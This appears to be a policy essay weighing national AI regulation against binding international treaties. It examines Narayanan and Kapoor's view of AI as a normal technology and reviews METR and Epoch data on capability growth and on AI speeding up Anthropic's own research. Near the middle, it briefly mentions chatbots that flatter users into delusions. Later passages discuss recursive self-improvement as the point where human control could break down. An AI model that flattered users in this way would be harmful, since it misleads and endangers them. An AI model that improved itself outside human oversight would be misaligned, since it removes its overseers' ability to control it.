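# The case from slow AI progress for national regulation before binding international rules

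## National rules, international rules and the speeds of AI progress

Most rules on artificial intelligence (AI) that carry penalties are national or come from the European Union (EU), which legislates for its members much as a single state would. Some governments and researchers also want treaties that would bind the states whose companies build the most capable models. Others argue for waiting. They expect AI to change society over decades, because people and organisations take up new tools slowly. On this view, states can regulate at home, learn from accidents and from each other's laws, and leave binding global rules until they know more.

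The argument draws on the work of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, whose effects take decades to unfold and which people can keep under control. Critics answer that a capability can be dangerous before it is widely used, that slow harm can still be irreversible, and that slow progress with many developers may create problems no state can solve alone. The dispute is about how far one country's law reaches, what a treaty would add, and what "slow" describes.

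### How far a national rule reaches

Lawyers call the reach of a state's law its jurisdiction, and they distinguish the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. A state's power to make rules extends well beyond its borders. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists six grounds on which a state may regulate. A state may regulate conduct within its territory. It may also regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home, as competition authorities do when foreign firms fix prices, and it may regulate its own nationals wherever they act, as the United States does when it forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials. The other three grounds are harm to a state's nationals, threats to its security such as counterfeiting, and a few offences of universal concern such as piracy. Several states can have a good claim to regulate the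 same conduct, and customary international law has no rule for ranking their claims.

The power to enforce is much narrower. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not enforce its law on foreign territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. *The concept of jurisdiction in international law* (Ryngaert, 2015) explains that a government can still arrest a suspect who enters the country, seize property that a defendant holds there, or ask another state for help, which it may not get. So a regulator can fine a foreign AI developer that has assets in its country, but it cannot send inspectors into the developer's offices abroad.

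A regulator gets much of its leverage over foreigners from controlling access to its market. Ryngaert gives the example of the EU's emissions scheme, which required foreign airlines to surrender allowances even for miles flown outside Europe if the flight took off or landed at a European airport. Other governments have responded to such broad claims of jurisdiction by passing laws that forbid their companies to cooperate with foreign competition cases, and by threatening action at the World Trade Organization.

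The EU AI Act's *Article 2* applies the same technique to AI. It covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and organisations in the EU that use AI in their work. It also covers foreign firms when someone in the EU uses what their systems produce, such as a Canadian agency that uses AI to rank job applicants for a French employer. But the Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. The Act does not cover a foreign laboratory that trains a powerful model, keeps it in-house and sends none of its output to the EU.

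The same gap exists outside European law. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on AI models in operation, finds that every strong control available to a single jurisdiction binds the cooperative firm that runs a model on its territory, but none binds a foreign provider that does not sell there or a state that hosts its own model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) also points out that developers can trivially move a model between countries, while the legality of training or using it may change at the border.

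Smaller countries often regulate less than their legal powers would allow. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers states such as Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates. Of 97 sector-specific provisions, 25 apply to AI providers. Only four of those concern evaluating the general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. The enforceable sectoral rules all apply to systems already running inside supervised organisations.

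Countries' legal claims overlap even over data centres, which look like the easiest thing for national law to govern because they cannot move. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) compiled 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, or 48% when projects are weighted by investment, which the study uses as a proxy for computing capacity. Both the host country and the United States can claim authority over these projects, the first because of where the building stands and the second because the operator is American. The figures are rough, since they come from public reports up to the third quarter of 2024 and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. They also warn that a legal claim is not the same as control, which depends on enforcement power,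 the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

### From declarations to inspections

A state may try to influence what is beyond its own reach through other states, using instruments that commit governments to very different degrees. The least binding is a declaration of principles. When the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, its members accepted a political expectation but no treaty obligation. The binding covenants on human rights came 18 years later. Firms follow technical standards for the sake of compatibility. The International Organization for Standardization publishes dimensions for shipping containers, and a container from Shanghai fits a crane in Rotterdam although no treaty requires those dimensions. A standard becomes compulsory only if a law or contract requires it.

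A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets general duties and leaves the specifics to later agreements. For example, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change obliges its parties to report on their emissions and to cooperate, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol added numerical targets for industrialised countries. Other treaties set precise duties from the start, such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which included timetables for cutting the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

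Treaties with inspection go furthest. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that enforcing the treaty has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. Inspectors would also need different tools from domestic regulators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of controls on the chips that run AI, finds that a treaty's verification body needs substantially different things from such controls than a domestic regulator does. The regulator has legal authority over the companies it oversees, while the verification body has to satisfy governments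 that may distrust one another.

An instrument is binding if the states that join it consent to obligations under international law, and non-binding if they only state intentions or expectations. Whether it is binding depends on what the parties meant to undertake, not on the document's title.

Once a state consents to be bound by a treaty, a breach is a legal wrong, so the other parties can demand that it stop, claim reparation and take proportionate countermeasures. A government cannot use its domestic law as an excuse, and a change of government does not end the commitment unless the new one withdraws on the treaty's terms. But a binding treaty does not guarantee enforcement. The climate convention binds its parties but has no penalty for high emissions, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. A widely followed voluntary standard may well change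 more behaviour than a vague treaty. Monitoring and enforcement need their own institutions, and "binding international regime" here means the legal promise and those institutions together.

Treaties of this kind mostly bind states, and they affect a company only once its government has turned them into domestic law. An AI treaty would therefore work through national regulators. Since both approaches rely on national regulation, the choice is whether governments should first regulate as each sees fit or promise one another now to regulate in a certain way.

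### Four meanings of slow progress

"AI progress is slow" can be a claim about capability, diffusion, economic effect or takeoff. Capability progress is growth in what the best systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them. Diffusion is the spread of AI through society, along with the changes in work and organisation that its use requires. Economic effect covers output, productivity, wages and jobs. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, which is slow if it takes many years and fast if it takes months or less.

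Narayanan and Kapoor build their case on the gap between capability and diffusion. In their terms, invention is developing new AI methods, innovation is making products from those methods, adoption is an individual's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process. In an example from a review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool in large numbers.

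To extend the example, suppose that in one year language models go from drafting contracts like a student to drafting them like a senior partner. Capability has grown fast, but diffusion is slow. Most firms still draft by hand because they have client secrets to protect and no procedure for checking a machine's work. The few firms with the tool use it for an hour a week, and the price of a contract has not changed. The example does not show how fast takeoff would be, since a later model might or might not automate AI research and improve within months.

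Electricity had a similar lag. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric dynamos barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Even fully automating a task can have a modest economic effect, because the price of the automated work tends to fall and people move to tasks that machines do not yet do.

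Slow progress in one sense is thus poor evidence of slow progress in another. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff and expect AI to take a gradually larger part in its own development, without a sudden break. But their main argument does not depend on this. They say it would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because products, habits and institutions would still change slowly. Rapid gains on capability tests do not refute that claim, and someone who fears a fast takeoff can accept that offices are slow to adopt AI.

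The argument that AI's dangers will emerge slowly because AI diffuses slowly also assumes, as Narayanan and Kapoor state, that risks arise mainly from deploying AI and much less from developing it. In their later essay, they recognise a limit to the argument from diffusion, since an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. On misuse, they rely instead on the balance between attack and defence and on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

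### Three reasons for preferring national rules

People may prefer national rules to a binding treaty because they think that there is time to learn, that global agreement is unattainable, or that their own country would lose its lead under a treaty. Someone can hold one of these views while rejecting the others.

The argument that governments have time to learn draws mostly on the view of AI as a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to regulate new high-stakes uses of AI as they arise. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices to which automated trading may have contributed. Regulators then introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that accidents from careless adoption fall mainly on the country that permits it, which gives each government its own motive to regulate well. This claim doesn't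 depend on the speed of AI progress, but the case for national regulation first needs it as well as slow progress, because a government with decades to learn still has little power over harm that comes from abroad. Delaying treaties is an inference from their view. They don't call for it, and they list more international cooperation on AI among the measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be.

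Writers who think international agreement is unattainable give political reasons. Deeks (2023), in *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, concludes from efforts to agree on norms for hostile cyber operations that global agreement on the use of AI in national security will be very difficult without an international crisis. In the near term, she expects states to develop norms mostly at home, with some work among close allies. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the think tank Carnegie Endowment, extends the doubt to civilian matters. It predicts that for many AI issues, treaties will be impossible in the short and medium term, and progress will begin with non-binding agreements. Deeks's evidence concerns national security, which the EU's AI Act largely excludes, and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise set military AI aside.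 Her evidence is therefore weak support for leaving ordinary commercial AI to national law.

The Carnegie Endowment paper names competition among major powers, and among leading companies, as a powerful incentive against global rules. A government that is ahead may expect a treaty to hold back its own firms while others cheat or catch up. But fear of losing a lead is an odd argument for national rules, because a strict domestic law burdens home companies and leaves foreign competitors free, whereas a treaty with reliable inspection would burden both. That fear supports keeping domestic rules light more readily than it supports introducing them before international ones.

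Only the argument that there is time to learn depends on slow progress, and it would fail if AI turned out to move fast in the sense that matters for harm. Faster progress would not make it easier for rival states to agree, and it would probably make a lead seem more valuable. Someone who opposes a treaty because agreement is difficult, or because a lead is valuable, can therefore accept any forecast of AI's speed without changing position.

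## The argument for national rules first, premise by premise

The argument that governments have time to learn has six premises:

1. AI does serious harm mainly through use, and use spreads slowly.
2. Harm therefore shows first in small, visible cases.
3. Institutions can turn those cases into rules in time to prevent worse.
4. Different rules in different places produce knowledge about what works.
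5. Harm from lax rules falls mainly on the lax jurisdiction.
6. Global rules fixed now would contain errors that are hard to undo, and waiting costs little.

The conclusion is that states should regulate AI at home, revise their rules as evidence comes in, and postpone binding international rules until they know more.

The conclusion that treaties should come later is an inference from Narayanan and Kapoor's work, and several of the premises are also partly reconstructions. In their 2025 essay, they argue directly that AI use spreads slowly, that regulators can respond, and that accidents stay mostly local. They also discuss early failures and having many regulators, but for narrower purposes than premises 2 and 4. They warn against premature rules without mentioning treaties, and never claim that waiting for a treaty does little harm.

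### Slow spread and early warning

The first premise rests on a sequence of steps from invention to products, adoption and diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect delays at every step, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. This took over two decades because safety limited how much each round of road testing could grow.

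They also cite a list of about 50 uses of machine learning that they compiled with colleagues. All of them predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and most use statistical techniques that are decades old. Organisations have reason to be careful with newer techniques. Epic, an American maker of health-records software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly relying on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

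Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation also slows the spread of AI, citing American supervision of medical devices and the EU's AI Act. If AI spreads slowly through hospitals partly because of regulation, a country without such regulation may have less time than the premise assumes.

Premise 1 also conflates two arguments that Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) separate in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. The economic argument is that better capabilities do not remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is mainly that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a reader can coherently accept one argument and reject the other. The distinction matters here because slow adoption by organisations does not hold back attackers.

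The closest support for the second premise in the 2025 essay is an account of how organisations come to trust a system. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let such a system make important decisions, so failures would come while the stakes were low. The example concerns AI that misreads its instructions, and it assumes that organisations extend trust step by step.

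Consumer products often skip those steps. The *Guide* mentions the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users, including the delusions known as "AI psychosis", and notes that this surprised most observers. Companies can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, even if most of them rarely use it. So the first visible harms may not be small, and many cases may have occurred by the time anyone recognises a pattern.

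Self-driving cars are also the main example for premise 3. American federal, state and local regulators set standards, gathered evidence and could revoke a company's licence. Waymo, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as the most cautious company, became the leader. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety records helped cause these outcomes. That is plausible for Cruise, but a few companies cannot establish a general rule, and the essay leaves open how much Tesla's aggressive approach will hurt the company.

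Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a case that went worse. Regulators were slow to act on the algorithms that choose what people see, and researchers still dispute how much harm the algorithms do. After a car crash, by contrast, investigators can usually trace the harm to a product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Carmakers and regulators have also had a century to develop safety standards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so premise 3 will hold for some uses and fail for others unless governments gather evidence early.

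By May 2026 they were more pessimistic about institutions. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists what governments would have to do to prepare society for AI's risks: pass laws, allocate money, coordinate agencies and build early warning systems. They do not think the American federal government is good at any of this, after decades of added procedure and growth in the number of people able to block a decision. Their work therefore supports the claim that institutions can learn in time, but gives less reason to expect that the American government will.

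### Many regulators and local harm

Premise 4 draws on what Narayanan and Kapoor call polycentric regulation, which means having several regulators instead of one. They would like these regulators to be diverse and ideally to compete. They also want regulation by sector, because companies' reasons for racing to cut safety depend on the industry. American garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat operators all cut safety when workers or customers bore the cost of accidents. The races ended when regulation shifted that cost to the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor list inspections, liability and labelling among the ways to do this.

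The regulators in Narayanan and Kapoor's example of self-driving cars all belonged to one country. Unlike countries, American states share a federal government that can override many of their rules and courts that can settle disputes between them. When Narayanan and Kapoor do compare jurisdictions, they contrast the EU's precaution with the American preference for regulating after harm is known, to show that international rivalry has not pushed every government towards a hands-off policy. They do not claim that the EU and the US are learning from each other's results. Treating national differences as a source of knowledge extends their view and needs separate evidence.

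Narayanan and Kapoor argue for premise 5 by comparing nuclear weapons with nuclear power. Rival states raced to build the weapons but not the power stations. Opposition to nuclear power came from the people who lived with the risk of an accident, and in many countries it severely held back the industry. Narayanan and Kapoor think that accidents with otherwise benign AI applications resemble accidents at power stations, so governments have no obvious reason to race to loosen their rules. They concede that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home to make its AI industry the global winner. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, because the United States and China were competing much more to develop models than to adopt them hastily.

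The claim covers only accidents and expressly excludes cyberattacks on foreign countries. The analogy also has a weak point, since even nuclear accidents do not always stay local. Fallout from the Chernobyl reactor crossed much of Europe in 1986, and within months states had negotiated a treaty that requires early notification of such accidents. Most nuclear safety rules remained national, but governments still wanted a binding agreement on the cross-border part of the problem.

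### Resilience, nonproliferation and the cost of early rules

The first half of premise 6 rests on Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that regulation can "prematurely freeze" business models and product categories. In their examples, a law may label all of insurance "high-risk", even though insurers use AI to read scanned forms as well as to decide claims. It may hold the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for risks that depend on how customers use the model. Or it may recognise only two kinds of decision, fully automated and not, and so discourage companies from trying new forms of human oversight between the two.

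They point out that none of this is an argument against regulation. American drone rules of 2016 replaced legal uncertainty with clear requirements, and registrations and commercial uses rose rapidly. The examples also don't concern treaties, so the case against early treaties needs the further claim that errors are harder to correct once many governments have agreed to them. An example in the 2026 essay gives this claim some support. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. A country can undo its own mistake in this way, but if the mistake is in a treaty, it can only withdraw or persuade the other parties to change it.

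Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to nonproliferation, meaning policy that limits how many actors can obtain a powerful capability. Examples include export controls on chips, licences for building powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They argue that such limits are infeasible to enforce because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. They also think the limits do harm. If a few companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model affects every product that relies on it, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A society that relies on keeping a capability scarce is also poorly prepared if someone steals or leaks the model.

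They prefer resilience and would put most defences where an attack lands. Against fraudulent emails, for instance, they would rely on filters and safer browsers, because a model that writes a persuasive message has no information about whether it is for marketing or theft. Against biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and control dangerous materials. These defences work whether or not attackers use AI, and defenders do not need to know which model was used.

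The 2026 essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, if it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency powers. An intervention that meets more of these criteria needs a stronger justification.

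They apply the test with some flexibility. They place reported American plans for voluntary evaluation of models before release low on the scale, since this could give defenders time to prepare, and they call export controls on chips a modest intervention. But they expect any attempt to keep capabilities out of circulation to escalate. AI has no bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, which nuclear controls could target, and they estimate that public models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. A government that wanted to keep capabilities contained would therefore have to restrict open-weight models and then paid access to closed ones, and it might face the same demands again with the next powerful digital technology.

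These criteria do not count equally against every treaty. A treaty in which governments promised to tell one another about serious AI incidents would restrict no one's products and would hardly count as extraordinary. A treaty that required licences for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of the time, would meet the first two criteria, because it would act on anticipated harm and burden companies that had caused none. It would not meet the third if legislatures debated and ratified it in the ordinary way. The argument against nonproliferation therefore applies to one family of treaties and does not cover agreements about reporting or shared warning systems.

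The second half of premise 6, that waiting does little harm, has the least support in either essay. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the slow pace of regulation as a problem even if AI spreads no faster than it does now. In 2026 they warned that governments that fail to invest in resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures later. On their account, waiting does little harm only if a government uses the time to build resilience.

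### What Narayanan and Kapoor leave open

Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate analysis, so a supporter of national rules cannot cite them against a treaty on autonomous weapons.

They sort resilience measures into four groups and expect three of them to help whatever AI turns out to be. Those three include international cooperation, research funding, transparency requirements and incident reporting. The fourth includes polycentric regulation, open models and more competition between developers. They recommend this group cautiously, because its measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. In case AI develops differently from what they expect, they also ask governments to become readier to change course. They are therefore more confident about cooperation between states than about having many regulators, which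 makes their work awkward support for putting national variety ahead of international agreement.

They have also become more explicit about what would change their minds. The main candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The *Guide* concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote lecture in July, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" such a break occurs, though he was not very worried about it.

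Narayanan took this further in a September 2026 Substack note about a chart from the AI developer Anthropic on the automation of its own research. He expects people to remain necessary even if AI can do every task that someone can specify, because work that is hard to specify will remain between those tasks. He considers this human bottleneck essential to staying in control. He thinks control could break down if AI improved itself in a closed loop without people, and he calls regulating that loop more important and more tractable than setting limits based on computing power or expected harm. He quotes a statement from OpenAI that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today. However, AI does seem to be speeding up research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores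 rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two.

Narayanan's proposal is hard to reconcile with the first two premises, though it does not mention international rules. In 2025 he and Kapoor approved of regulators who focus on how people use AI, with exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers. A closed loop would run inside a laboratory before any customer had the result, so slow adoption would give no warning of it, and a regulator could inspect only the laboratories in its own country.

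### How much weight each premise bears

The premises about the slow spread of AI use, early warning and institutional learning support the argument only if all three hold. If use spreads slowly but harm stays hidden, regulators have nothing to learn from, and if harm is visible but institutions can't act, the warning doesn't help. Even together, the premises support only iterative regulation, meaning rules adopted in steps and revised as evidence comes in. An international body with the power to amend its rules could also regulate this way, so the premises explain why rules should stay open to revision but don't settle who should make them.

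Premise 5, that harm is mainly local, comes closest to supporting the conclusion without the other premises. If each country suffered all the harm from its own lax rules and none from anyone else's, it would not need other countries' promises for protection, however fast AI advanced. But the premise is only that harm falls "mainly" at home. Suppose 99 of 100 accidents stay in the country that allowed them and the last one spreads worldwide. The premise is then true if one counts accidents but may be false if one counts victims.

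The premise that varied rules are valuable is the easiest to give up, because a country can regulate sensibly at home even if nobody learns from its example. Variety does strengthen the case for national rules over uniform ones, but only as long as failed experiments mainly hurt the places that try them.

Premise 6 depends on the other premises, although it looks sufficient by itself. If early global rules would lock in errors and governments lose little by waiting, they should wait. But the claim that they lose little is close to the conclusion and needs support from the other premises. Without that claim, the argument shows only that early rules are likely to contain errors, and a flawed rule can still be better than none. The argument therefore needs slow use, early warning, capable institutions and local harm together to show that governments lose little by waiting. It also needs the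 difficulty of correcting treaties to show that acting early has serious drawbacks.

Where harm crosses borders, slow progress can even be a reason to start treaty talks early. Governments would have more time, but they would need some of it for negotiations, which often take years.

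## How fast AI capability and AI use are growing

Each sense of "slow" needs its own evidence. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan pairs new AI methods with benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), products with trials of whether they help people work, early adoption with surveys, and diffusion with economic indicators.

### Capability

The best-known measure of capability is METR's time horizon. METR has AI systems attempt software tasks that human experts have also completed, and records how long the experts took. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running list of results, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that METR expects the model to complete half the time. The model itself may need only minutes for a task that takes a person a day. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires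 the model to succeed 80% of the time.

METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes and that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's figures for other models: about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

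In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these results for METR with a set of tasks that includes much longer ones. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, whereas doubling every seven months would roughly triple it.

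The estimates are least certain for the strongest models. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest. The 12-hour estimate for that model had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, so Lee could not tell in April whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real. The older estimates look more reliable. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks in January, most results stayed within the earlier confidence intervals.

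The kind of task matters more than the statistical noise. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and is rewarded for success. This works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, which are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports how models did on the tasks in METR's November update that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and Kapoor said he was not surprised.

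The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, measures capability more broadly by combining a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI uses at least four scores per model from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks, which lets it compare models after older tests have become too easy. The units are arbitrary, so a score is informative only in comparison with other scores. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Globaia, a website that plots the index.

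Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. In a later analysis, Epoch AI put the growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year and described it as linear. On this index, the best models have improved quickly but at a steady pace for two years.

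The two measures are reasonably consistent. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. This is only a consistency check, since the rule comes from METR's measurements and both measures rely on benchmarks that leave out much of what people do at work.

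### Use and economic effect

Generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, gained users faster than personal computers did, but measured by hours of use it may have spread more slowly. In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used it, whereas personal computers had reached 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that most people used AI rarely. It took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, which translated into a rise in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. They add that a personal computer was expensive, while trying a chatbot costs little or nothing.

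Those figures are more than two years old, and the models have improved greatly since. Yet in a Mint column of November 2026, the economist Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, still described adoption by mainstream businesses as slow overall. Some early adopters have software agents that negotiate contracts or match invoices to deliveries, but the bank Rajan uses had no chatbot that could reliably sort out a problem with a transfer. This is one economist's impression rather than a survey, but he takes the laboratories' progress seriously.

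Software is a harder test for the claim of slow adoption, because programmers took up AI early and computers can check much of their work. Yet two studies from 2026, one by He and colleagues and the other by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found that output rose far more than finished releases did. To see how this can happen, suppose that writing code takes 30% of the time needed to produce a release, and that AI makes this part ten times faster. The whole job then takes 73% as long as before, so a team can finish about 37% more releases. Writing code even faster would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining time goes on deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing what breaks.

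In his history of factory electrification, Paul David attributes the delay of nearly 40 years to a similar problem on a larger scale. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines, so the machines had to stand along the shafts. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved them little. The large gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of production. That often required a different building, and an owner whose old factory still worked had little reason to scrap it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that companies also had to experiment to learn how to organise the work.

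A firm that gives its staff a chatbot without changing its approvals and handovers is like the factory with one large motor. The comparison gives a good reason to expect a lag, but it can't be used to predict how long the lag will be. Firms can change software without constructing a new building, and AI companies have strong reasons to get their customers to adopt AI quickly. Rajan reports that Anthropic, under pressure to earn back what it spends on training, has launched a joint venture called Ode that places its engineers inside companies outside the technology industry. If this works, he expects competitors to feel pressure to follow. Forty years is therefore a poor forecast for AI, even if David's explanation of the delay is right.

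David's account also explains why consumers adopted AI faster than firms did. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe or help with a letter needs no new equipment or permission, and can ignore a bad answer. A hospital or bank has to fit the tool into a shared process and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

Sometimes a profession changes little even after AI becomes good at its central task. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years. In his slides, Narayanan cites projections that radiology will keep growing for decades. He adds that no identified capability at which radiologists outperform AI seems to explain this, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks.

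### AI's part in AI research

AI companies face fewer of these obstacles than almost anyone else. They build the tools, employ people who know how to use them and can try a new model before its release. AI should therefore affect work at these companies sooner than at a bank or a hospital.

Anthropic has published estimates of how much its progress has accelerated. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) cites two of them from documents released with the company's models. They put progress at 1.5 times the earlier rate or more with Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times with Haiku 5.5. METR then examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 key staff. Its report of 5 November contains the estimate that Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in one.

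METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the researchers would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but considers this share very uncertain. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that METR is confident the cause was not a faster increase in training compute, the computing power used to build models. People still direct the research, and AI mostly assists them.

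Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls. Those who used the company's most capable internal model thought on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company equally. The two figures are compatible, since the total pace would roughly double if AI sped up 55% of the work twelvefold and left the rest unchanged.

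Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the details could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and judged that the public one understated the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). A regulator who relied on the public report would have had outdated information.

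The doubling also has other possible explanations. METR says that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement. Naam argues that much of the company's visible acceleration came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This may be compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments, but it is a reason to be cautious about the 80% share.

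OpenAI's measures come closer to everyday research. In September and November 2026 the company published data on how often its AI completes real internal tasks of different lengths. Naam calculates that its models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after he adjusts the figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Google's data give about nine minutes. Forecasts that convert ECI scores into time horizons imply tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the project may work up to ten times faster. Even allowing for this, the forecasts are three to four times too high. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

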